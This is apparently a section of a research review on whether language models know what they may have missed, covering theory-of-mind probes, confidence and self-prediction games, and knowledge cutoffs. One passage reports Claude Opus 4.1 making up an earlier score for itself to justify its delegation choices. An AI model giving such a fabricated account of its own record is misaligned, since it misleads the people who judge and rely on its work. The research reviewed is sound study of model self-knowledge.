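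Deleting events was error-prone. In 50 questions that Jeon and Lee inspected by hand, GPT-3.5-Turbo using SimToM treated events the character had missed as known in 18% of cases, and events the character knew about as unknown in 30%. With their own method, the figures were 2% and 6%.

SimToM shortens a story to the events Sally saw, and answering from that shortened story is the right way to predict where she will look for her marble. Deleting events cannot help a player who has left an apple in a box, because the story already contains only what the player saw or heard. A model that answers from this story will say "an apple", which doesn't settle whether the player still knows what is in the box. To decide that, the model also needs an explicit statement of what the player doesn't know.

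Jeon and Lee's method mostly produces statements about reported events, such as Owen moving a radish while Liam is away. The apple story has no such event. One line in their examples is more relevant. After Liam leaves the front yard, the model writes that he "no longer knows about any events that happen in the front yard". With "you" in place of "Liam", this line would serve much the same purpose as the extra sentence in Ackerman's list. Jeon and Lee asked only about characters in stories, but it would be easy to add an experiment to the game that asks a model what it does and doesn't know before it acts.

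### What written reasoning adds

Before they act, reasoning models typically restate the events and work out what each player knows. In effect, they write their own version of Ackerman's list, which may be why reasoning and the list both help. Once the text contains "I left, and B is still inside, so B may know something I don't", the model only has to choose an action. DeepSeek-R1's failures show that restating the facts isn't enough. Both unsuccessful traces contain every fact the model needed, and one includes the rule about undescribed changes, but the model doesn't stick to the conclusion in either.

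The benefit could also come from the extra computation that writing allows, regardless of the words. Researchers have tried to separate the effect of computation from that of content by having models produce meaningless filler tokens before they answer. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that models can learn to use such tokens for reasoning, but only with carefully designed training. A model without that training is therefore unlikely to gain much from the extra steps alone, which suggests that the content of the trace matters. An experimenter could test this in the game by making a model write a row of dots as long as a typical trace before it chooses an action.

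How reasoning models succeed is less clear. Extra changes in who knew what did not reduce their performance on the self-knowledge task, which suggests that they were not updating a record of their own knowledge after every event.

At least three mechanisms would leave their accuracy unaffected:

- The model checks at the end whether it is outside while others are inside, and asks if so. It does not need to consider what it knows.
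- The trace eventually includes words that trigger a memorised response, for instance if "I can't be sure" tends to precede a question. Ackerman allows for this possibility but thinks the pattern with "I" and "you" counts against it.
- The model does represent its own epistemic state, but works it out once, when it has to decide, instead of keeping it up to date throughout the story.

The third would be real self-modelling, but the load experiment cannot distinguish it from the other two. Neither can the self-knowledge scenarios, because the player has either stayed in the room since seeing the object go in or is outside at the end. The player should therefore ask exactly when it is outside. A scenario in which the player leaves and comes back would remove this correlation. The containers are closed, so returning to the room does not reveal whether someone swapped the apple while the player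 was away. A model that checks only where it is at the end would pass, while one that tracks what it has missed would ask B.

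## What has been found inside the network

Measurements inside the network could help show whether a model that asks B about the apple has worked out what it may have missed or has only checked that it is outside. Researchers have used such measurements to trace how models track characters' beliefs in stories and how they register that a name is unfamiliar. The apple story requires a sign inside the model that something may have changed in its own absence, but nobody appears to have published a search for one.

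### Reading and changing a model's numbers

Researchers call the numbers that a network computes for each token its activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose each story produced only two activations. Two stories in which a woman sees a colleague swap her milk give (3, 1) and (2, 0), and two in which she misses the swap give (0, 2) and (1, 3). With weights of 1 and −1 and b = 0, the weighted sums are 2 for the first pair and −2 for the second, so the probe gives a probability of 88% that she saw the swap in the first pair and 12% in the second. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, so a computer finds the weights, and researchers then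 test the probe on new stories.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain something correlated with the label, which may not be what the researchers were looking for. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, trained probes to detect whether a fact, such as who coaches a football team, had changed since a model's training data ended. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a changed fact above an unchanged one, was 0.94 to 0.98 across six models. But questions about changed facts mostly mentioned recent years, so a probe could have relied on the year. When every question concerned a year after the model's cutoff, the scores fell to between 0.80 and 0.93. In the apple story, a probe could likewise separate players who left from players who stayed just by detecting the words "You leave the room". A failed probe is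 only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out.

A model may not use the information a probe finds, so researchers also change the activations directly. One method, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave a model a story in which David fills a bottle with beer, and asked what Bob believes the bottle contains. The story doesn't mention Bob, so the model answered "unknown". When they copied in the activations for Bob from a run where Bob had filled the bottle, the answer became "beer". Another method, steering, adds a multiple of a chosen list of numbers, or "direction", to the activations.

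A large enough change to a model's activations, in almost any direction, can change some of its answers. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied models that had learned both an outdated fact and its replacement, such as a former and a current chief executive, but preferred the outdated one. Adding "As of 2024" or a similar phrase to the question often brought out the newer answer. Steering the activations in the direction that such phrases move them switched 29% to 62% of the answers, depending on the model, but a random change of the same size switched 18% to 31%. Even an effect well above that baseline doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction. Elbadry and colleagues found a direction that made outdated answers less likely when they added it to the activations, but removing it from Llama-2 changed none of 300 answers.

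### An all-seeing "self"

Judging by its title, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* seems to answer the question about the apple. In it, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) probed the attention heads of Mistral-7B, a small open model. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another.

In one of the stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. Zhu and colleagues added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained probes to predict whether it was true from Noor's point of view and from that of an "oracle". Probes could predict the oracle's view from many attention heads. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. Probes could predict both views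 from some heads.

They then steered the most informative heads while the model answered questions about what characters believed. The table shows the effect of steering them towards "true for the character, false for the oracle".

| Percentage correct | Character misses the change | Character sees the change | Both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no steering | 33 | 95 | 31 |
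| Mistral-7B, random push | 33 | 97 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 66 | 85 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, no steering | 47 | 73 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, random push | 49 | 72 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 74 | 63 | 38 |

For Mistral, this is good evidence that the direction affects how the model reasons about beliefs. The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker. Steering improved its answers about characters who had missed the change but worsened its answers about those who had seen it, and a push in a random direction did slightly better across both versions combined. The steering may simply have made DeepSeek more likely to answer that a character was mistaken.

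The "self" in the title is the oracle, which Zhu and colleagues define as an omniscient spectator. They treat its view as the model's own because the model has read the whole story. The oracle knows about the almond milk because a sentence reports the swap, but a player outside the room has no sentence reporting what has happened to the apple. For that player, the statement "The box contains an apple" would need the label "can't tell". The probes had only the labels "true" and "false", so they could not have detected a representation of the model's own ignorance even if Mistral had one. They did show that a model can keep a character's belief separate from the facts of the story, which is the ability that the Sally–Anne task tests.

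Later research has mostly kept this setup. In a follow-up on more models, Van Duijn and colleagues report that the omniscient view was fairly stable, but the representations of other people's beliefs shifted with irrelevant changes to the prompt. *Mechanist* (2026) identifies "belief heads" in two model families that matter when a model has to separate its knowledge of the world from what it has read about someone's beliefs.

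*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied similar probes to models that process video. Two figures move between three rooms, and the labels again contrast one figure's view with an omniscient one. The dataset also records what each figure can perceive, with everything behind a closed door masked out. A model shown only this masked view would be in much the same position as the player outside the room.

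### How a model looks up what Bob believes

Prakash and colleagues worked out in more detail how a model arrives at a character's belief. In their basic story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. They call the process they found a lookback. An "address" sits beside information the model may need later, and a matching "pointer" appears where the model has to answer. An attention head matches the two and fetches the information, much as a cloakroom attendant uses a numbered ticket to find a coat.

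The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

1. *Numbering (layers 20–34).* The activations mark Bob as the first character and the bottle as the first object. Carla and the cup are second.
2. *Binding (layers 33–38).* The token "beer" now carries the address "first character, first object", along with its own number, "first drink".
3. *Finding the right drink (layers 34–52).* The question "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" creates a pointer with the numbers for Bob and the bottle. It matches the address at "beer" and brings "first drink" to the last token.
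4. *Fetching the word (layers 52–56).* "First drink" now serves as a pointer itself, and the model uses it to retrieve the word "beer".

An experiment by Prakash and colleagues supports the third step particularly well. They took a story whose right answer was "coffee", the second drink, and replaced the activations at the last token with those from another story, whose right answer was "tea", the first drink. When they did this between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. That answer was wrong in both stories, but it makes sense if the copied activations encoded "first drink" without specifying which drink that was. Copying the activations after layer 56 produced "tea". The same mechanism also appeared in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

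In other stories, an extra sentence says that Bob can observe Carla's actions. The model creates a reference for this sentence in layers 10 to 23, and between layers 24 and 31 it uses a copy of that reference to fetch information about Carla. It then includes the coffee in her cup in Bob's beliefs. Replacing the activations for "cannot observe" with those for "can observe" changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the model fetches Carla's number, but stories with only two characters cannot confirm this. With three characters, none of the three models consistently solved the visibility version.

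### What the mechanism would need for an absent player

In the apple story, a lookback that binds you, the box and the apple would return "apple" both before and after you leave. That correctly identifies what you last saw, but doesn't indicate that you have left. At least three things would have to be different for the model to register its own absence in this way.

- "You" would need a number like Bob's, so that statements about who can see what apply to the model's own player as well.
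- "You leave the room" would have to work as a visibility statement that takes effect at a particular moment. "Bob can observe Carla's actions" covers the whole story, whereas leaving cuts you off only from what happens afterwards.
- The model would need some way to mark the apple itself as possibly out of date. The visibility lookback retrieves an event that the story describes, and an unseen change leaves nothing in the text to retrieve.

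The third requirement is the hardest. The "unknown" answers don't meet it, because the prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" about any container that a character never saw anyone fill. That rule would not apply to a player who saw the apple go in, because that player has a belief.

Claude Opus 4.6 seems to use a shortcut for an absent teammate, checking who is outside at the end. Ordinary binding might be enough for this, since the model would only have to look up "outside" for "you" and "inside" for B. An experimenter could copy activations from a story in which B leaves into one in which the player leaves. If the model then began to act on its own absence, it would evidently have the necessary mechanism but not normally apply it to itself.

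### Names that a model does not recognise

Models have internal signals about some limits of their own knowledge. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for these signals with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break activations down into a small number of features, many of which people can recognise. They sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs by whether Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, could recall facts about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James, and another almost only on unknown ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown.

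These features influence whether the model makes things up. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature, the 2B version refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could even refuse to answer about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. They also altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce the "unknown" signal, and refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the model normally relies on that signal. The "unknown" feature works partly by making the later heads that retrieve facts about a name attend to it less.

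Asking the model directly was less informative. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unfamiliar names, and strengthening the features changed this only slightly.

### Having no fact and having an old one

Ferrando and colleagues caution that these signals may be specific to recalling facts and need not imply other kinds of self-knowledge. A model that can detect when it has no facts about something needs another source of doubt to detect that a fact it does have may be out of date, because the search for that fact succeeds. In the apple story, a model that only checks whether it has an answer will find "apple" and detect no problem. A famous football club whose coach left last week would likewise activate the "known" feature, making a confident outdated answer more likely.

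Elbadry and colleagues' results suggest that the two kinds of doubt also look different inside a network. Their probes for changed facts scored 0.80 to 0.93, while methods based on uncertainty, correctness or consistency averaged 0.49 to 0.56. The direction for changed facts was almost perpendicular to those for correctness and uncertainty. The probes also scored 0.91 on a set of questions where a baseline scored 0.71. That baseline used the persistence formula described earlier, 1 − exp(−rt), to estimate the chance of a change from how often the fact had changed in the past.

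It is odd that a model holds any information about changes that happened after its training data ended. It may have picked up signs that a change was coming, but Elbadry and colleagues did not establish where the signal comes from. They found that when a fact had changed between two models' cutoffs, the probe score on the same question was almost always higher for the model with the earlier cutoff. However, each model had its own probe, with labels based on its own cutoff, so some of that difference may come from the probes. We also don't know whether the models use the signal, because the steering experiment tested a different direction. The signal also concerns facts stored in the weights, whereas the apple is in the context.

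### A model's own position in a scene

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) comes closer to the apple story. It uses trained probes to read an agent's beliefs about where it is in a grid world, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. An experimenter could adapt this to test unseen change by adding a second character who might open or close the door while the agent is elsewhere. The probe would have to detect whether the agent still treats its last observation of the door as current.

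Some evidence suggests that models can represent uncertainty about a state they cannot see. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of symbols produced by hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and produce visible symbols. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it with every symbol. Linear probes accurately recovered these probabilities from the language models' activations (R² of 0.83 to 0.99), and interventions indicated that the models used these probabilities to predict the next symbol.

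Unlike Zhu and colleagues' oracle, this observer has limited information. The contents of the box are also a hidden state once you have left the room, and the probability that the apple is still there should fall from 1 as time passes. But Balcells and colleagues' models could learn how the process behaved from the symbols in the prompt, whereas the apple story has no information about how often people move things.

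A direct test would train a probe on whether the contents could have changed unseen, rather than on whether the player has left. In some stories everyone would need to leave together and lock the door, and in others the player would need to come back to a closed box, so that the probe could not infer the label from the words "You leave the room". If the probe succeeded, the experimenter could take stories in which the player stayed, push the model's activations towards "may have changed", and see whether it began to ask B. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) suggests also checking whether a model's report about itself shares its computation with the decision it describes. Here, that would mean comparing the computation behind the answer "No, I don't know for certain" with the computation behind the choice to ask B.

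Outside researchers can run these tests only on models with open weights. The six models that provide Ackerman's best evidence of a self-modelling deficit are all proprietary, so for now only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could run the tests on them.

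## Judging one's own confidence and predicting one's own answers

Researchers can test whether a model acts on doubts about its own answers and whether it can predict what it would say without access to its internals, so these tests cover proprietary models as well as open ones. Many models have both abilities to some degree. If either ability amounted to awareness of one's own changing knowledge, a model with that ability should notice that it may no longer know what is in the box.

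### Confidence and the Delegate Game

Psychologists test whether animals can judge how sure they are by letting them skip trials and checking whether they skip the ones they would probably have got wrong. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted this method for language models in the Delegate Game.

In Ackerman's game, a model could either answer a hard question or hand it to a teammate, and its goal was for the team to answer as many questions correctly as possible. Ackerman had already tested the model on every question to find out which ones it got wrong. The game prompt included 50 earlier questions, with the model's own answers and whether the teammate had got each one right. The model could use this record to judge its teammate, but it received no feedback on its own answers. To choose well, it needed some internal sign of how sure it was.

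A model could also decide whether to answer based on how hard a question looks, for example because it is long and full of symbols. Ackerman therefore controlled for subject, question length, the share of characters that weren't letters and, where available, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Ackerman then measured the partial correlation between getting a question right before the game and choosing to answer it in the game. This correlation would be about 0 if the model used only the surface features in the controls.

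Many of the 17 models scored significantly above 0, but the highest partial correlation was 0.3. Few models had a significant result on all four question sets, which covered science and general facts in multiple-choice and short-answer form.

This measure is conservative, because a model can be confident and wrong. For models that return the probability of each option, Ackerman also used entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread:

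H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A model that gives each of four options 25% has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of the others has about 0.24 bits. The partial correlation between entropy and the choice to delegate was nearly 0.5 for the best model, and newer models generally did better than older ones.

Having a signal didn't guarantee that a model delegated well. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better than either partner would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on short factual ones. OpenAI's models nearly always delegated too little, GPT-5 most of all. When Claude Opus 4.1 had room to explain its choice, it sometimes made up an earlier score for itself. It delegated one question citing a score of 11 out of 50, and answered another citing a score of 32, although its prompt contained no score for it.

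Surface features often influenced models as much as their own uncertainty did, and nearly 30% of the features that predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction. In *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, an earlier report on the same project, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept delegating questions whose answer was a person, though it did about as well on those as on the rest.

The model might delegate without assessing its confidence, simply because no answer stands out and the option to delegate is the most likely next token. Ackerman tested this possibility with a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer, then saw the question again if it chose to answer. The effect was smaller but generally remained.

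Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, changed the confidence signal directly. They let Gemma 3 27B decline to answer multiple-choice questions. From the questions it answered correctly, they took 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and computed the difference between the two groups' average activations. On new questions, steering the model in the high-confidence direction made it decline less often, and steering it in the low-confidence direction made it decline more often.

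The model had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the direction cannot simply separate right answers from wrong ones. But it may partly encode an inclination to decline, because Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with the probability it gave to declining. That would make the result less surprising. Based on their analysis, they attribute most of the effect to confidence moving between the options.

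### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate what it is about to say. Ackerman shows the model a question it has answered before, tells it that the earlier answer was wrong (whether or not it was), and asks for a different one. The model doesn't see its earlier answer, so it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

A change in the wording of a prompt can change an answer by itself. For comparison, Ackerman therefore told models that their previous response had been "lost in transmission" and asked them to choose again. If a model changes a share n of its answers after this neutral message and a share g in the game, its score is

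(g − n) / (1 − n).

A model that changed 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% in the game would score 0.5. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

These results are harder to interpret than those of the Delegate Game. Picking one of the four options at random would have changed the answer 75% of the time, more often than any model did. Models could also raise their score without anticipating anything, by guessing, choosing an option they considered implausible, or making their choice noisier. Ackerman looked for signs of each strategy, and only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had success on both question sets that none of these strategies could explain.

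Grok 3 shows why the other models' results are ambiguous. According to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, when Grok 3 changed its answer to a science question, it switched to its original second choice 71% of the time, compared with a chance rate of one in three. It looks as if the model knew its first choice and avoided it, but its probabilities were also more evenly spread than before, as they would be if it had just added noise.

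Models were also more likely to change an answer they had been unsure of, whereas a person who could foresee their own answers would find it easiest to avoid the ones they were sure of. A network might also pass all of Ackerman's checks just by lowering the probability of the option that currently looks best, without representing any earlier answer of its own.

Predicting one's own answer also seems to be a different skill from judging confidence. The OpenAI models did best in the Second Chance Game, but the only model that improved its team's accuracy in the Delegate Game was Anthropic's.

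### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Much of the research on self-prediction builds on an experiment with models that are now old. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about properties of answers they had not given. A typical question was what the second character of the model's response would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have said "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

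Models were bad at predicting their own behaviour without specific training, so Binder and colleagues trained Llama 70B on examples of its own behaviour. They then trained GPT-4o on the same kind and number of examples of Llama's behaviour, and repeated the procedure with the roles reversed. The table shows how often each model predicted correctly on new types of prompt.

| | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
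|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, although GPT-4o was the more capable of the two. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues concluded that the models had privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer with the same behavioural data would not have.

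In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which shifted its behaviour on other prompts too. The new training included no questions about what the model would do. Even so, on prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

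Binder and colleagues suggest that a simpler mechanism, self-simulation, could explain why the model appears to track changes in itself. In self-simulation, the network computes the answer it would give ("Fuji") in its earlier layers and extracts the second letter in later ones. If that is right, the prediction follows the new behaviour because the same altered weights produce both. The model doesn't have to detect that it has changed or store information about its earlier behaviour.

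Self-simulation would also explain why the models could not predict the length of a long response or the name of the main character in a story they would write, since both are hard to compute in a single forward pass. Models did not always predict their own behavior better than another model did. Llama predicted whether it would abandon an answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted the same behavior in Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

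### From 623 to 622

Newer models still make simple mistakes about themselves. Zeng and colleagues asked models for the combined weight of Grace, who weighs 125 pounds, and Alex, who weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. Alex weighs 4 × 125 − 2 = 498 pounds, so the answer is 623 pounds. The researchers then added a note that Alex's recorded weight "in this dataset" was 497 pounds.

With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, and Claude Opus 4.7 in only three. When Zeng and colleagues showed the models both versions and asked whether the note would change their answer, all three said it wouldn't. GPT-5.5 explained that it would still use the stated relationship between the weights.

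GPT-5.5 seems to have described what a sensible solver would do. Claude gave nearly the same explanation and happened to be right about itself, so a correct prediction is weak evidence of self-knowledge when the model's actual answer is also the sensible one. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same habit on a programming problem. It gave a 92% chance that its code would use one of a list of built-in functions, because that is the usual way to solve the problem, but only one of five samples did.

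The full benchmark has nine tasks, such as predicting how often the model would get a question right or which part of a prompt influences its answer most. Raw accuracy can be misleading because a model whose answer changes after only 5% of edits would be 95% accurate if it always predicted no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which gives the most common or average answer regardless of the question. They call the result skill, which has a maximum of 1. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 0.147.

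Even this figure may overstate the models' skill. In two of the nine tasks, a model has to predict its full output or write an edit that would change its answer. The dummy scores zero on both by definition, so any success counts as skill. Zeng and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train three open models to predict their own behaviour. The table gives their skill before and after training on a mixture of tasks, for the full benchmark and for the seven tasks where the dummy's score is not zero by definition.

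| | All nine tasks, before | All nine tasks, after | Other seven tasks, before | Other seven tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | −0.104 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | −0.013 | −0.002 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | −0.027 | −0.001 |

Training improved all three models, but on the seven tasks they only matched the dummy. Some of the improvement came from learning to reply in the required format. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better predictions accounted for 88% of the gain in Qwen's raw score, 45% of Llama's and 38% of GPT-OSS's.

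Zeng and colleagues also repeated Binder and colleagues' comparison. After training on how often an edit would change an answer, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, which is evidence against privileged access. But Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did (0.129 against 0.067 for Qwen's behaviour, and 0.125 against 0.085 for GPT-OSS's). Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether the behaviour is its own.

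### How far privileged access goes

Results from other recent tests are just as mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour as accurately as Llama did, and vice versa.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own past behaviour and asked them to predict how they would do on new tests. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with the results. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, reached 0.28. Models were no better at predicting themselves from their own record than from another model's, which suggests that the useful information was in the record.

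By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had models explain their answers and tested whether the explanations helped a separate model predict their answers to related questions. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage could come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning before answering, had the advantage too. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) likewise found that, after training, models explained their own internal processes better than more capable models explained them.

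These findings can all be true because the tasks require different information. A model may have an advantage in describing its own activations, which no other model shares, but not in predicting whether a misleading hint will sway it, because that depends on tendencies most models share. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but is not universal or reliable.

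### When the model changes instead of the world

An agent's epistemic state can change because the world changes or because the agent itself does. Training on Claude's answers changed GPT-4o, and the note about Alex's weight changed GPT-5.5's context. Each change affects that model's next answer, so the model can in principle discover the effect by working out the answer again. Moving the apple unseen does not change the model, so working out the answer again cannot reveal the move.

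New text in a conversation is the more common kind of alteration, and a model's confidence should rise or fall with the content of that text. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested this on small open models by varying the user's second message. The user asked again, agreed, or said the answer was wrong, and in some versions also supplied a right or wrong answer. Tran tracked four measures of confidence through the same conversations, and they gave conflicting results.

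In Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when the user only repeated the question or supplied the correct answer. The probability of the words in its answer often rose at the same time. The probability the model gave to its own answer being true hardly changed unless the user argued for a wrong answer. When the argument persuaded the model to give up a correct answer, this probability fell by 0.85 on average. The score from a probe that Tran had trained to detect correct answers rose both when the model corrected a mistake and when it stuck to one.

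When the models changed their answers, it was almost always because the user had supplied an answer. Tran tested 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after one repetition. Further repetition corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. When the model had the option to decline, it did so on 94% of the questions it kept getting wrong, but also on 62% of those it kept getting right. It could therefore identify the questions it was likely to get wrong to some extent, but not precisely.

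*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes checking whether confidence matches accuracy at every turn, not just once. Tran reports that, in this research, persuasion made the match worse, and the probability of the model's answer could rise just as it switched to a wrong one. Tran also cites a study by Lathkar of multi-step questions, in which having one confirmed fact could make models more likely to be confidently wrong until they had the rest of the facts.

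Tran's models are far smaller than today's best, and the drop in stated confidence occurred mostly in one of them. Still, a single confidence figure is a poor guide to whether a model has taken in new information. In all these conversations, the user at least said something about the answer, whereas nobody tells the player outside the room anything about it.

### What this means for the self-knowledge task

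These results give little reason to expect that a model good at judging its confidence would ask B about the apple. In the Delegate Game, an uncertain model spreads probability over several answers, but in the apple story probably no other answer is nearly as likely as "an apple". A model that followed its confidence perfectly could therefore pass whether or not it had left the room.

Results from two models tested in both of Ackerman's studies support this. In the interim report, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 showed a significant ability to act on their confidence on all four question sets. Without written reasoning, neither did notably better than chance on the self-knowledge task. GPT-4o was also one of the three best models in the Second Chance Game, so being able to anticipate its own answers apparently didn't help it much on the self-knowledge task either.

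To solve this problem, such models have to be less confident only when they have been out of the room. If they were less confident in general, they would also ask B when they had never left.

The dispute over privileged access matters less for the self-knowledge task, because anyone who reads the story can tell that the player has left and that others are still with the box. A model with no privileged access could still do the task perfectly by applying to itself what it would conclude about any other player.

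An experimenter could use any model that returns token probabilities to test directly whether leaving the room affects its confidence. The model would answer "What is in the box?" in pairs of stories that differ only in whether the player has left. If the probability of "apple" stayed the same, leaving would not have affected the model's confidence in its answer. If the probability fell, the experimenter could check whether the model acted on the difference when it had to choose between itself and B.

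## Time since training and time since the last look

A language model in use is like someone who has left the room in Ackerman's game, because the world has kept changing since training ended and its weights were fixed. There is a second gap during a conversation, because the model does not run between messages. If it looks up a share price and the user replies three hours later, the reply follows the price in the context just as it would if the user had replied after a second. Ackerman's game marks the start of the absence with the sentence "You leave the room", but a model outside the game may get no such sentence.

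### Where a model's knowledge ends

A knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends. Developers often publish this date, but it can be a poor guide to what the model knows, and the model's own answer can be worse. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested 35 models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week, and used an algorithm to look for dates at which a model's answers suddenly got worse. The table compares those dates with the developers' published cutoffs and the models' own answers.

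| | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

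More than half of the models gave a cutoff earlier than the last measured drop. GPT-OSS-120B's answer is nearly three years before the cutoff its developer states, but it matches the cutoff of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. GPT-OSS-120B may have learned the date from text by or about GPT-3.5, though this is a guess.

A model's knowledge of events can also decline before it ends. On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on questions about events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model's first round of training ended in early 2023 and that later rounds added newer material selectively. But models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Amazon and others also scored lower on events after February 2023, so the cause may be something they share, such as the questions or the text available on the web.

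A model's knowledge can extend up to a few months past the cutoff date its developer states. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the stated date may cover only the main training data, while user feedback collected later adds a little newer information.

Pęzik and colleagues told the models to say "I don't know" instead of speculating. On events after the last measured drop, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of the time, Grok-4 77%, GPT-OSS-120B 32% and Gemma 3 4B 13%. Most of these questions are about a particular event, so a model can decline simply because it has no answer. A high rate therefore doesn't show that the model allows for changes it hasn't seen.

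The death of the boxer George Foreman on 21 March 2025 is a harder case. A model asked when he died might reply that he is still alive, which was true when its training ended. Pęzik and colleagues mention this reply only because their automatic grader might wrongly mark it as correct, but it is the same error as claiming to know that the apple is in the box. They also found a real example with higher stakes, in which Llama 3.1 70B gave advice about lead in factory workers' blood based on older, less protective American thresholds. It expressed no doubt that its information was current and did not mention the stricter limit that the EU had adopted in February 2024.

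### Taking the end of training for the present

A model needs both today's date and its training cutoff to calculate how much time has passed since the cutoff. Without a clock or a date in its context, it can only estimate today's date, and its estimate tends to be close to the end of its training data.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used two methods to measure which year a model treats as the present. They asked models for the year directly, and had them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there", where "was" treats 1960 as past and "will" treats it as future. A model's implied present is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more likely than the past forms. In 13 models that had only been through pre-training, the first stage of training, the implied present was on average within 0.85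 years of the end of the training data.

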